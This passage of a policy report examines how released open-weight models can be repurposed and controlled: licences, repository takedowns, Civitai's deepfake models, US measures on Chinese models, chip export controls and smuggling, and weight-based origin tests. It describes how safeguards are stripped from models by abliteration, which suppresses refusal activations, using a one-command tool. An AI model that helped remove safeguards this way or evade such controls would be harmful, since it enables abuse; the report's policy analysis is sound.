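The stricter terms in some newer Chinese licences concern money, not military use. The House Homeland Security Committee notes that they require some large commercial users to negotiate a separate agreement. *Moonshot's Kimi K3 triggers debate over US bans* (Feng, 2026) reports that when Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3 on 27 July 2026, developers anywhere could use, copy, modify and distribute the model. Most of the Chinese military units that ask for Qwen or Kimi are probably not breaching any licence, and a Chinese company would be very unlikely to sue the Chinese military if they were.

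Chae and colleagues propose a version of Apache 2.0 rewritten for models, with the use policy as part of the licence. They also want repositories to remove or restrict models that people repeatedly misuse. A better licence would strengthen a developer's case against a company with offices and assets in a country with working courts. Chae and colleagues accept that enforcement across borders would remain difficult, and they leave to future studies the question of whether models with better terms are misused less.

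### What a repository can remove

A repository has more direct power than a developer because it can delete the model file. Hugging Face can also close an account or label a model as unsuitable for some audiences, and developers can require people to identify themselves before downloading. Hugging Face's rules ban sexual content made without consent, although *Video Deepfake Abuse* (2025) describes models on the site that broke this rule.

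Somebody has to notice a forbidden model before a hosting company can act on it. By March 2026, users had posted more than 100,000 derivatives of Qwen alone, far more than any staff could test. According to *Monet* (Wang, Xu and Lin, 2026), a study of image models made for harmful purposes, Hugging Face relies heavily on reports from users. Users are unlikely to report a military derivative, since a model trained on artillery manuals looks like any other technical model. An army also has no reason to upload its model to a public repository.

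Models without safeguards are easier to find because their makers advertise them. *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (10a Labs, 2026) identified 3,471 models on Hugging Face from which someone had deliberately removed the safeguards, all posted between January 2024 and early March 2026. The search relied largely on keywords, so it probably missed models whose makers didn't mention the removal.

Removing safeguards has become much easier. A method called abliteration finds and suppresses the pattern in a model's activations that accompanies a refusal. Until late 2025, this took some knowledge of how the networks work internally. Then a free tool called Heretic made it possible with one command, and the number of new models without safeguards rose from about 89 a month to about 338.

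Deleting one of these models from its original page has little effect once other people have copied it. Volunteers compress popular models, storing each weight less precisely so that the model can run on a laptop, and post the results under their own accounts. 10a Labs counted 8,164 compressed copies, about 2.4 for every original. Other people had made roughly 1,800 copies of one producer's 192 models.

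10a Labs concludes that this copying makes the supply resistant to enforcement. But it also found that three accounts had posted 52 per cent of the compressed copies, which may be a weakness. One of those accounts, with 936 copies, has since disappeared from Hugging Face along with its models. A repository could quickly close the other two. Casual users would then find fewer models ready to run, though the effect might not last, because software does most of the compression and anyone could take over the work.

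Ollama, a program that downloads models and runs them on a personal computer, may be a better place to restrict these models than Hugging Face. 10a Labs found 1,643 software projects that use or recommend models without safeguards, and judged a quarter of them explicitly malicious. Of all the projects, 43 per cent mentioned Ollama in their instructions and 14 per cent mentioned direct downloads from Hugging Face. One family of models, Dolphin, powered 30 per cent of the projects, mainly because Ollama's catalogue includes it. If Ollama dropped Dolphin, many amateur developers would probably use whatever else the catalogue offered, though skilled developers would load the Dolphin file by hand.

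### Payment companies and Civitai

Civitai, a site for sharing image models, is the best test of what outside pressure on a repository can achieve. Many of its models were small add-ons, called LoRAs, that enabled a general image model to reproduce one person's face, often for pornography. *Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI* (2025) found that 33,804 of the 221,304 items it surveyed on the site, about 15 per cent, targeted real people. *Deepfakes on Demand* (2025) reported almost 15 million downloads of such models. Users added nearly 2,400 in December 2024, and one person had uploaded 975.

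Civitai depended on card payments, partly because it sells a currency called Buzz that users spend on generating images. In April 2025, under pressure from payment processors, it stopped users from earning money on content that showed real people and made that content harder to find, according to 404 Media's *Payment Processors Force AI Site Civitai to Remove Incest and Diapers*. This wasn't enough to keep its processor, and 404 Media's *Civitai, Site Used to Generate AI Porn, Cut Off* reported that card payments would stop on 23 May. That month Civitai banned all models designed to reproduce real people, which it had hosted for years. It cited both the payment companies and new laws, according to 404 Media's *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow*.

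The effect on the supply of models is less clear. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* found that users had organised to save the banned models and had posted more than 5,000 of them on Hugging Face. If Civitai had about 34,000 such models, that is roughly one in seven. Many of the rest are presumably still on private drives and smaller sites, but someone looking for a model of a particular person can no longer expect to find it with one search.

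No one seems to have counted the banned models both before and after the ban. Wang and colleagues identified only 935 models for depicting real people across eight sites, in data updated to May 2026. They searched with about ten keywords for each kind of harm, whereas the earlier survey covered a large part of Civitai's collection, so comparing the two counts doesn't show the ban's effect. The lower count is still consistent with fewer people advertising such models openly.

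Wang and colleagues found that the day after Civitai tightened its rules on 23 April, large numbers of its harmful models appeared on CivArchive, an index of models from other sites that publishes no content rules. The number of new harmful models on Civitai itself barely fell, from 451 in April to 446 in May. This is weak evidence that the rules failed, because the study counts a model as harmful if any of seven sites restricts what it does, and Civitai's own rules may have allowed many of these models. The evidence on copies is stronger, since CivArchive listed 997 models that had disappeared from Civitai but were still available to anyone.

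Wang and colleagues traced many of the files behind CivArchive's listings to 942 repositories on Hugging Face. About 80 per cent of these repositories had no description, which makes them hard for other users to notice and report. They recommend that sites share digital fingerprints of the files they remove. This would catch exact copies, but changing a single weight gives a file a new fingerprint.

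Demand doesn't seem to have fallen either. *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks* (2026) tracked forums and websites through the spring of 2025, when Congress passed a law against such images and the largest site for them, MrDeepfakes, shut down. The paper found that activity moved to other sites, and it found no evidence of an overall slowdown. In five of the seven cases it examined, forum sections devoted to this material grew faster than the same forum's other sections.

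Pressure from payment companies changed what one important site would host and probably made particular models harder to find, but no study has shown that people made fewer abusive images. The same pressure could also work on companies that sell text models without safeguards, such as Venice.ai, which commissioned a Dolphin model and charges customers to use an uncensored service. Payment companies can't affect someone who downloads a free copy, or a Chinese military unit that pays its suppliers under a contract instead of with a credit card.

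### Hosts and the American proposals on Chinese models

A hosting company runs a model on its own servers and sells access to it, so it has some of the control that the developer gave up by publishing the weights. More people depend on hosts for the largest models, because these models need far more memory than an ordinary computer has. Kimi K3, for example, has 2.8 trillion parameters, which take up 1.4 terabytes of memory even at half a byte each.

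Hosting companies don't always use their control. Wang and colleagues found 3,930 harmful image models offered through two of them, nearly all at Runware. The reseller that probably supplied the attacker in South Korea did not refuse the requests either.

US officials became interested in hosting companies for a different reason. They worried that American companies would come to depend on Chinese models that might have hidden weaknesses. The Chinese company Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026, and the model scored near the top of industry tests at a much lower price than its rivals, according to Just Security's *Regulate, Don’t Ban, Chinese AI Models*. Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026) reported that parts of the administration were reviving plans that others had blocked in 2025. The report relied on unnamed sources, and neither the White House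 nor the Commerce Department commented.

Congress has since taken up procurement, and the main proposals had reached this point by mid-October:

| Measure | Who would have to comply | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Security guarantees, and liability for breaches | American companies that host Chinese models | Blocked in 2025, discussed again in July 2026, not adopted |
| Adding more Chinese AI developers to the Entity List | Companies that deal with those developers | Approved by an interagency panel for DeepSeek, but on hold |
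| Ban on federal use and purchases | Federal agencies and their software suppliers | Bill introduced on 1 October |
| Ban on defence use and purchases | The Defense Department and its suppliers | In the Senate's defence bill, not yet law |

Much of the opposition came from people who wanted to protect competition. David Sacks, by then an outside adviser to the White House, wrote that the leading closed laboratories wanted the government to eliminate their open-source rivals. One of Axios's sources said that those laboratories or their allies brought the administration a new idea for banning open models every three to five months. OpenAI and Anthropic would gain customers from a ban, which is a reason to examine their arguments carefully but does not affect whether a Chinese model is safe to use. Many opponents also have money at stake, because American companies save a good deal by using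 Chinese models.

Other critics doubted that a ban would work. Uko (2026), in *Trump administration reportedly reviving push to ban Chinese AI models*, noted that companies can download the weights and run them privately, which could make a ban nearly impossible to enforce. The commentary *Panic over Moonshot’s Kimi K3 is a sputnik moment for ‘open’ AI* (2026) added that everyone outside the United States would still have the models, so a ban would hold back American researchers without reducing the danger from hackers. The point about hackers is sound. Uko's point is less convincing for large businesses. Few of them would secretly run banned models to save on computing bills, because they have auditors, insurers and employees who might report them.

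Diplomacy also slowed the proposals. *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026) reported in June that the administration was delaying the Entity List decision to avoid friction with Beijing. After Kimi K3 appeared, *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* (Uren, 2026) said new listings seemed certain. But *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) found that none of the Chinese open-weight developers under discussion had been added to the list by mid-October.

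A listing might achieve less than either side expects. The list mainly restricts exports to a company, and someone who downloads a published file sends the company nothing. Zhipu's listing didn't stop Hugging Face, an American company, from openly using GLM-5.2 in July, although Axios's source said that a listing would effectively cut off American access to a developer's models unless the user had a licence. A listing would probably still frighten cautious companies away from DeepSeek or Moonshot, and it would make it harder for those developers to buy American technology.

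Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) reported in August that the White House's framework for voluntary review of new models explicitly doesn't restrict open models after release, and that officials were negotiating over Chinese models separately. Since then, the procurement bans have made the most progress. By mid-October, the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had passed different versions of a defence bill, and the two chambers still had to agree on a text (Cooper and Burke, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate*, 2026).

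The Senate's version names ten Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba, Zhipu and Moonshot. According to Zhou, it also covers models substantially derived from theirs, whether by fine-tuning, compression, merging or training on their outputs. The separate House bill would stop agencies from buying software built on a banned model. Such rules could change which models many companies use, even if those companies never sell a model to the government, because a software firm would rather maintain one product than two. They also require suppliers to know where their models came from, which is often hard to establish.

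The House committees that investigated Chinese models asked Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor, for documents about their use of the models. The first recommendation in the committees' November report is to build an American alternative, and the second is to find out which models organisations are running. That order makes sense if the aim is to reduce dependence, since companies chose the Chinese models for their price and performance and will need replacements.

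### Users who run their own copies

These American measures would protect American organisations from Chinese models but would do almost nothing to stop anyone from repurposing those models. A Chinese military unit that runs models on its own sealed network doesn't need an account with a hosting company, or a repository once it has the files. It isn't a supplier to the US government, so it has no sales to lose under a procurement ban. The same is true of any army that can afford a few racks of servers and the staff to run them.

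Making hosts liable would mainly affect ordinary customers. A hospital that uses Kimi through an American host would probably switch to another model if the host raised its prices or dropped the service. A criminal could rent the same model from a host abroad, perhaps at a higher price and with a greater risk of fraud.

Private companies have more influence over a person who has a harmful purpose but little skill and no servers. He finds models through a search page, runs them with a program like Ollama or through a hosted service, and may pay by card, so several companies have a chance to turn him away. Hosting companies have the best chance when he wants one of the largest models, such as Kimi K3, because he needs someone else's machines each time he uses it. He can keep a small image model on a laptop for years after every website has deleted it.

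## Computing power as a point of control

Even people who run their own copy of a model need chips, which are physical goods, and only a few companies make the best ones. According to Morrison Foerster, the United States has tightened its controls on exporting advanced chips to China since October 2022, with some reversals. Whether such controls can limit the repurposing of released models depends mostly on how many chips repurposing requires.

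### Training, fine-tuning and running a model

Training a new model, fine-tuning an existing one and running it need very different amounts of computing power. The usual estimate for training a model with N parameters on D tokens is 6 × N × D operations. To process one token, the computer uses each parameter in about one multiplication and one addition, or about 2 × N operations in total. In training, it must also work out how to adjust every parameter, which takes about 4 × N more operations per token. Running a finished model skips that step, so it takes only about 2 × N operations per token.

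ChatBIT, the Chinese military chatbot, shows how little fine-tuning needs. If its 100,000 dialogues had 500 tokens each, they came to 50 million tokens, and one pass through them with its 13 billion parameters took:

6 × (1.3 × 10^10) × (5 × 10^7) ≈ 3.9 × 10^18 operations

Nvidia's A100, a server chip from 2020, can perform at most 312 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers. At 40 per cent of that speed, a realistic rate for training, one A100 would finish the job in about nine hours, and renting it for that long would cost perhaps $20. Three passes through the data would take a little over a day.

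In practice, one A100 doesn't have enough memory to adjust all 13 billion weights. That takes about 208 gigabytes, and the chip has at most 80. The team could have used three chips for three hours each, or LoRA, which trains a small correction to the weights, fits on one chip and skips part of the arithmetic.

The fine-tuning job takes nine hours on a six-year-old chip and about 25 million times less computation than the 10^26 operations at which the American rule on closed weights would have applied. No workable chip rule could cover it, because a limit that low would also cover university coursework, and with LoRA a good gaming card could do the same work in about a day.

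### The largest models and heavy daily use

The computing power needed grows with the size of the model and the number of people using it. Moonshot's Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, about 215 times as many as ChatBIT. The table compares the two models for an organisation of 10,000 staff, assuming each person uses 100,000 tokens a day, roughly the length of a book. The figures for Kimi K3 are upper limits, because very large models typically use only a small part of their weights for each token.

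| Job | Operations | Time on one A100 |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tune the 13-billion-parameter model on ChatBIT's data | 3.9 × 10^18 | 9 hours |
| Run that model for 10,000 staff for a day | 2.6 × 10^19 | 2.4 days |
| Train that model from scratch on a trillion tokens | 7.8 × 10^22 | 20 years |
| Fine-tune Kimi K3 on ChatBIT's data | Up to 8.4 × 10^20 | Up to 78 days |
| Run Kimi K3 for 10,000 staff for a day | Up to 5.6 × 10^21 | Up to 17 months |
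| Train a new model with 10^26 operations | 10^26 | 25,000 years |

Even for Kimi K3, fine-tuning needs less than a hundred-thousandth of the operations in the last row. Memory is a bigger obstacle. Adjusting every weight would take about 45 terabytes of memory, the combined capacity of 560 A100s. With LoRA, about 20 A100s would be enough, because they mainly have to hold a compressed copy of the model.

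Running a model can take far more computing power than converting it, because an army fine-tunes a model only occasionally but its staff use the result every day. In the example, Kimi K3 would need up to 520 A100s running around the clock, or about 26 if it used a twentieth of its weights for each token. An army that wanted its whole officer corps to use the best open model would therefore need a steady supply of good chips. It could reduce that need by choosing a smaller model. Radar Digital's *US restrictions delay Z.ai and Moonshot AI models* (2026) reports that GLM-5.4, which Zhipu presented on 23 November, has 750 billion parameters and, according to the company, performs as well as considerably larger models.

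Chip controls could therefore affect the training of new models, and perhaps the heavy use of the largest ones, but only if they keep the chips away from the buyers they target.

### Chip smuggling in 2025 and 2026

American prosecutors have brought a series of cases over Nvidia chips bound for China. In Houston, a businessman and his company pleaded guilty in October 2025. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *U.S. authorities shut down major China-linked AI tech smuggling network*, he and others exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of chips over about seven months. The largest case concerns servers from the American manufacturer Super Micro. Singh, Freifeld and Nellis reported for Reuters in March 2026 that prosecutors had charged three people, including a co-founder of the company, with helping to smuggle at least $2.5 billion of American AI technology to China.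 The U.S. Department of Justice's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million* (October 2026) announced charges against the owner of a Californian technology company. The FBI alleges that he sold servers to the Chinese government, and this alleged sale makes the case the closest of these to military use.

EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026) adds a Taiwanese case and gives the state of several others:

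| Case | Quantity | Outcome by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Houston network | At least $160 million of H100 and H200 chips | Two guilty pleas, two further arrests, more than $50 million of chips seized |
| Super Micro servers | At least $2.5 billion | One guilty plea, one denial, one defendant at large |
| Californian company owner | More than $300 million of servers | Arrest on 1 October |
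| Keelung, Taiwan | 74 of 130 servers with Nvidia's B300 chips | Nine people indicted in August |

Most of these figures are allegations, and they cover only the schemes that investigators found, so they can't show what share of smuggled chips gets through. The seizures in Houston came to nearly a third of the value in the guilty pleas, but that fraction is not an interception rate, because the investigation also covered people who had not pleaded guilty.

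The methods resemble those used to obtain ordinary electronics for missiles. Prosecutors in Florida allege that a firm called Janford Realtor, which had never completed a property deal, bought chips for China. In a Los Angeles case, the paperwork named Malaysia or Singapore as the destination, and exports there needed no licence at the time. In Houston, prosecutors say that workers at a warehouse removed Nvidia's markings and relabelled the goods with an invented brand, SANDKYAN.

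The allegations about Super Micro's servers are more worrying for anyone who hopes to enforce a rule by inspection. In August 2025 the company's compliance team recorded 2,107 servers. EconoTimes reports that, according to the indictment, the inspectors had seen non-working dummies because the real servers had already gone to China. That December, on the eve of a Commerce Department inspection, a recording allegedly shows the broker Willy Sun and others using a hair dryer to move serial-number stickers from one machine to another. Sun then allegedly answered questions while posing as an assistant at the buyer's law firm. *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in Nvidia chip smuggling case* (Holloway, 2026) reported Sun's guilty plea in October. The co-founder has pleaded not guilty and is due in court in May 2027. Prosecutors have charged neither Super Micro nor Nvidia.

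If each of the 2,107 servers held the usual eight chips, there were about 17,000 chips in total. If those chips were H100s, they could complete a training run of 10^26 operations in about six months. Smuggling on that scale could help a laboratory train a leading model.

Converting a model takes so few chips that even a very good control would probably let enough through. The Chinese military laboratory that asked for H100s in May 2025 wanted sixteen, which is two servers' worth. Two servers cost about $600,000, roughly one four-thousandth of the value involved in the Super Micro case.

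Chips may also reach China through companies that buy them legally. Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, describes reports of $12 billion in chip deals between Nvidia and Megaspeed, which may have sent some of the chips on to China. On 8 December the Justice Department unsealed an indictment alleging that an executive working on Megaspeed's behalf had conspired to divert servers to China, according to PBS News' *Chinese CEO working on behalf of Megaspeed diverted Nvidia AI chips* (2026). A CBS News investigation, described in Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia AI Chips Reach Chinese-Linked Firms, Raising US Security Concerns* (2026), found that some Chinese-owned companies based in the United States had leased or sold advanced chips to other companies in Southeast Asia.

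### American chips in Chinese military tenders

Chinese military tenders suggest that some units are willing to accept the security risk of using American chips, although Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, has argued that this risk means the military "simply can't rely" on them. McFaul and Bresnick found hundreds of requests for advanced American-designed hardware made between 2023 and 2026. One laboratory wanted sixteen H100s and planned to use language models in research on how objects appear to radar and infrared sensors. In July 2025 another unit asked for a server with Nvidia's H20, a weaker chip designed to comply with American limits, to run a simulation system.

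Some units preferred to rent computing power. In July 2024 one asked for 10 million core-hours on a supercomputer (a core-hour is one processor core running for one hour) and required the supplier to be able to provide Nvidia V100 or A100 chips. A unit that rents does not have to import chips, because a Chinese supplier owns the machines.

None of these tenders proves that a supplier delivered the chips. McFaul and Bresnick also note that many requests require domestic technology, and that the documents can't show how many American chips the military uses. The evidence contradicts Huang's claim that the military avoids American chips, but doesn't show that the military depends on them.

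McFaul and Bresnick also argue that restricting civilian laboratories' chips should eventually slow the Chinese military, even if no military unit owns an American chip. The military uses models from these laboratories, many of which trained their models on American-designed chips. This is probably the best case for treating chips as a control on repurposing, but it applies only to models that don't exist yet. The military can keep using DeepSeek's published models whatever happens to the company's next training run.

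### The allegation about Kimi K3

In July 2026, a week after Moonshot announced Kimi K3, the White House's science director, Michael Kratsios, accused the company of breaking American export rules. According to Stan's *White House: Moonshot used banned Nvidia chips for Kimi K3* (2026), Kratsios wrote on X that Moonshot had acquired servers with Nvidia's GB300 chips and had also used GB300s in Thailand, "likely to train its AI models". The United States does not allow the sale of these chips to Chinese companies. Kratsios also accused Moonshot of distillation, saying it had trained Kimi K3 on the outputs of Anthropic's Fable.

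Huang disagreed with the White House about the remedy, arguing that the United States should embrace Chinese AI instead of banning it. Nvidia would like to sell more chips to China, so Huang has a commercial reason to take that view. According to Radar Digital, Moonshot has disputed that distillation explains Kimi K3's performance and credits its own changes to the model's design. This response does not address the point about chips.

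The law at the time treated acquiring servers differently from using someone else's. A company headquartered in China needed a licence to receive the chips anywhere in the world, so buying GB300 servers without one would have been a clear breach. Renting time on chips in Thailand may have been lawful, because the Bureau of Industry and Security had long treated cloud computing as outside its rules. The law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) traces that position to 2009. Kratsios's "likely" also leaves open whether Moonshot used the chips to train Kimi K3.

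### The November 2026 rule on remote access

The bureau narrowed this gap with a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026. The rule requires a licence to supply chips to a data centre anywhere in the world when the supplier knows that the centre will provide a significant amount of computing power to certain companies. These are companies that are headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in Macau or in a country under an American arms embargo, such as China. The rule still doesn't treat renting out a chip as an export.

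The rule also applies if a data centre bought its chips for local customers and later begins to serve Chinese ones on a large scale. Its owner or operator then needs a licence. Centres that already did so have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get one. The bureau will decide applications case by case.

The Bureau of Industry and Security now requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where it sees a higher than normal risk of diversion. Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt if the exporter files reports. The commerce secretary can add countries to the list, and the bureau threatens import restrictions and tighter controls against governments that tolerate evasion. Radar Digital cites a Financial Times report that Nvidia had suspended server deliveries to four Southeast Asian countries by late November.

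If a data centre in Germany wants to rent the equivalent of 1,000 H100s to a Chinese company, its supplier needs a licence because of the customer. The supplier would need no licence under the new rule if the centre rented only 500 to Chinese companies. If the data centre were in Malaysia, its supplier would need a licence even if every customer were Malaysian.

The difference comes from the rule's definition of a significant amount of computing power. Morrison Foerster gives the threshold as 12 million units of total processing performance, or TPP. A chip's TPP is its peak speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the number of bits in the numbers it works on. An H100 has a TPP of about 15,800, so roughly 750 of them would reach the threshold.

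At 40 per cent of their peak speed, 750 H100s would need more than ten years to complete a training run of 10^26 operations. They could train a model like DeepSeek's V3, which uses 37 billion parameters for each token and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, in about four months. They could repeat ChatBIT's fine-tuning in 13 seconds, and fine-tune every weight of Kimi K3 on the same data in under an hour. Running Kimi K3 for the imaginary staff of 10,000 would use at most about a fifth of their capacity.

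Even an expensive conversion needs less computing power than the limit allows. When OpenAI tested how dangerous an attacker could make gpt-oss, it assumed a computing budget of at least $1 million. At $2 per chip-hour, $1 million buys 500,000 chip-hours, or about four weeks on 750 chips. The rule can make it much harder for a Chinese company to train a leading model abroad, but it leaves ample computing power for anyone who only wants to convert one.

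Data centres can also divide their business. The threshold applies to a single centre or to a group of linked centres, whose networks let them share work as one. Morrison Foerster advises operators with several sites to check whether theirs count as linked, and to consider separating the machines that serve Chinese customers. A Chinese company could rent 700 chips from each of several unconnected firms. This would work poorly for training one large model, which requires chips to exchange data constantly, but well for fine-tuning many models or answering many users.

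The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, such as the programs that choose what a shopping site shows its visitors. These programs can run on the same chips as language models, so a data centre that claims the exemption has to know what its customer is running as well as who the customer is.

The United States has meanwhile loosened its controls on selling chips directly to China. In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) ended the presumption that the bureau would refuse licences for certain chips and introduced case-by-case review. The rule caps shipments of each product to China and Macau at half the volume sold for use in the United States, and excludes military users. Chinese companies may therefore be able to buy some advanced chips at home while needing special permission to rent similar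 ones abroad.

### The expected delay to Chinese models

The November rule could slow releases from Moonshot, which rents its computing power. People familiar with the company's operations expect the time between major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all access to chips abroad, according to Radar Digital's summary of a Reuters report. Kimi K4 might then not appear until mid-2027. Moonshot is looking for European suppliers and plans to evaluate Chinese chips.

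The estimate is a worst case from unnamed people close to a company that would benefit if Washington relaxed the rule. It is still plausible, since large training runs need thousands of chips that work well together. Delays at other companies are harder to attribute to chips. Zhipu had planned to release GLM-5.5, with about 3 trillion parameters, in November, but may now need until early 2027 or longer. The report attributes the delay partly to the growing difficulty of getting training data from competitors' models.

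An army that converts open models would lose less than the delay suggests, because it could keep using Kimi K3 and its successors or switch to another developer's model if that became better. By Raschka's measure, the best American open-weight model in early December was 84 days further behind the closed frontier than Moonshot's. If the controls stopped every Chinese laboratory, which is unlikely, a Chinese military unit could still download the American model and would be about three months worse off at first. The loss would grow if American companies also stopped publishing their best weights.

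### Small chips on drones

The controls on data-centre chips do not cover the small chips that run vision models on drones. The smallest version of YOLOv8, a popular public model for finding objects in images, has about 3 million parameters and needs about 9 billion operations to process one image. Processing 30 images a second therefore takes about 0.27 trillion operations a second. Nvidia's Jetson Orin Nano, a small computer for robots and cameras, is advertised as performing 67 trillion operations a second. Even at a tenth of that speed, it could process video from more than twenty cameras at once.

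Nvidia launched the developer version of this computer at $249 in December 2024, and hobbyists, universities and factories buy it from ordinary electronics retailers. It scores at most about 540 on the measure in the November rule, compared with 15,800 for an H100. A government could set the threshold low enough to include this computer, but would then also have to license many phones, whose chips have similar speeds.

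A ban aimed at one country works little better. Nvidia stopped selling to Russia in 2022, but Ukrainian intelligence found an Nvidia Jetson Orin board in the Russian V2U drone. The board probably came through resellers, like many of the foreign parts in Russian missiles. Small boards are even easier to smuggle than servers, since a suitcase can hold hundreds.

Price probably limits the use of Jetson computers in drones more than export law does. Some small attack drones cost less than $500, and a $249 computer would add about half to the price of a weapon that the army expects to lose on its first flight. Each new drone needs another computer, so higher prices or slower deliveries would be a recurring problem. A buyer who found the Jetson too expensive could use a cheaper board and a smaller model, with some loss of accuracy.

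### Customer checks by cloud providers

Cloud providers can refuse a customer at any point, while chip sellers can do so only before delivery. The November rule requires data centres, chip exporters and foreign chip factories to investigate their customers, including whether anyone in the listed countries directly or indirectly owns or controls them. Banks have similar duties, usually called "know your customer" rules. The cloud provider asks for company records, identifies the owners, checks the names against lists of restricted parties and looks for signs that the customer is acting for someone else.

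Such checks are practical for the largest customers. Renting 750 H100s for a year costs about $13 million at $2 an hour, so few customers do it, and a provider has good reason to find out who they are. Even a simple check should flag a property company that has no property deals but wants a thousand AI chips. A careful buyer would use a more convincing front, however, and if the allegations about Sun are true, some buyers are willing to deceive inspectors in person.

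The same checks are almost useless against someone who only wants to fine-tune a model. A customer who spends $20 on nine hours of computing looks like thousands of students and small companies. The provider could learn more by reading the training data, but businesses rent servers on the understanding that it won't, and a customer can encrypt the data until it is used. Criminals can also rent computing through a reseller, as the attacker on South Korean financial firms probably did, so the original provider sees only the reseller's name.

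The January rule on direct sales relies on customer checks where they are least likely to work. It requires the buyer of the chips to screen its own customers and prevent remote access by forbidden parties. A Chinese cloud company that bought the chips would have to turn away Chinese military units, even though it would have strong reasons to serve them and American officials would have little chance of finding out if it did.

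Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) proposes combining several controls, because smuggling and more efficient models have weakened the controls on chips. It suggests thresholds for training, identity checks in the cloud, and limits on who can send queries to a model and on what scale. Someone training and operating a leading model would find it harder to evade all three than any one of them, but an army that runs open weights on its own machines avoids them all.

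### Controls built into chips

A more ambitious approach would build the control into the chip, so that it remains after the sale. The Chip Security Act, which was still going through Congress in April 2026, would require companies to verify that AI chips stay in authorised locations. One way is to measure how quickly a chip replies to a message. The chip signs its reply with a secret key, so another machine can't easily answer in its place. No signal travels faster than light, which covers 300 kilometres in a millisecond. If a chip answers a server in Singapore within 10 milliseconds, the message and reply have travelled at most 3,000 kilometres in total, so the chip is within 1,500 kilometres of Singapore and can't be in mainland China.

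A location check that relies on a key inside the chip would have made the alleged deception with dummy servers much harder, because the key can't be removed with a hair dryer as a sticker can. It would also be cheaper than sending inspectors to every warehouse. But it would have found nothing wrong with the GB300s that Moonshot allegedly used in Thailand, if they were where their owner had declared them to be, because it locates only the chip, and the person using the chip may be in another country.

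A chip on a sealed military network can't reply to a location check. The manufacturer might suspect a problem, but a chip that had broken or was sitting in a box would also fail to reply. The control would affect the user only if the chip stopped working unless it regularly received a new permit. DJI did something similar when it made a battery update compulsory on its Spark drone. A permit system would be a much more powerful control than a location check, but foreign customers would have to accept that Washington could switch off their machines. After the order against Fable 5, they would have reason to take that risk seriously. Chinese regulators had already summoned Nvidia in July 2025 over suspicions that the H20 contained tracking or shutdown functions, and such fears help Huawei sell its own chips.

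Neither method restricts what an authorised owner does with a chip. Researchers have proposed chips that could also prove what kind of work they had done, but fine-tuning a model for artillery officers uses the same arithmetic as fine-tuning it for nurses. Any feature that requires new hardware would also leave existing chips unaffected, and an A100 from 2020 is fast enough to convert a model overnight.

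## Finding out whether a model has been repurposed

Enforcing a rule against repurposing an AI model requires answering three separate questions: which model a system derives from, what someone has altered it to do, and who is using it. If Ukrainian soldiers captured a laptop with a chatbot on it, engineers might establish within a day that its makers had started from Qwen. They would probably need documents or a prisoner's account to learn that an artillery staff had planned strikes with it.

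### Origin tests that read the weights

A developer fills a network with random numbers before training it. Training changes these numbers, but some of their starting arrangement survives, and fine-tuning disturbs it very little. Two developers who start from different random numbers end up with unrelated arrangements, even if they train on the same text. A tester who has the weights of two models can therefore look for a shared arrangement.

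Zhang and Goldstein (2025), in *Matrix-Driven Identification and Reconstruction of LLM Weight Homology*, start with the table in which a language model stores a list of n numbers for each word or word fragment. Their test pairs the n columns of one model's table with the n columns of the other's and gives the best pairing a score, c, which can't exceed n. They put the probability that two unrelated models would match this well at no more than about:

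p = n! × e^(−c²/2)

The factor n! is the number of possible pairings, and it corrects for the test having picked the best one. The team tried the method on a hard case by taking a small Qwen model with n = 896, discarding its table and training a new one for a different vocabulary. At that size, c has to exceed about 102 before the result counts as evidence. After 1.6 billion tokens of training, c was 94.5, so the test found nothing. After 12 billion tokens, c was 326, and the probability of a coincidence was about 1 in 10^20,806.

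Someone could evade this check for a while by replacing the table and training only briefly, but a tester could then compare other parts of the model. Adding random noise to the table is less effective. When the team added noise as large as the original values to the table of a Llama model, the model's score on a general-knowledge test fell from 54 per cent to 26, about what guessing would give, but the match with the original stayed above 99 per cent of its maximum.

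Zhang and Goldstein compared five tests of this kind on LeaFBench, a benchmark of 149 models. When each test's threshold was set to wrongly flag 1 per cent of unrelated pairs, the tests caught between 37 and 100 per cent of related pairs. Three caught more than 94 per cent, and Zhang and Goldstein's own test caught every related pair. A perfect score on 149 models, reported by the test's inventors, doesn't rule out rare errors, but origin is clearly the easiest of the three questions to answer when the weights are available.

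The tests show that two models are related, but a lawyer might want to establish more than that. Zhang and Goldstein's method can't determine which of two relatives a third model is closer to, so it might not settle whether a system came directly from Llama or from somebody else's derivative under different terms. It also misses distillation, because a model trained on another's answers need not share any of its weights. It would not detect the domestic systems that Chinese military researchers train on the outputs of American closed models.

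Even a strong-looking result can be disputed. *Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs* (2025) accused Huawei of building its Pangu Pro MoE model from Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 14B, because statistics of the two models' weights had a correlation of 0.927. Huawei said that it had developed the model itself. Chen, Shang and Liu (2026) tried the same method in *Who Built This Model?* and found that a cut-off of 0.92 did not cleanly separate independently trained models from models in the same company's series. They had rescaled the scores, so their 0.92 may not be exactly comparable with the original 0.927, and the method did well on LeaFBench, identifying 99 per cent of related pairs. Zhang and Goldstein list Pangu Pro MoE among models of unclear origin, which seems fair.

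### Origin tests that use only answers

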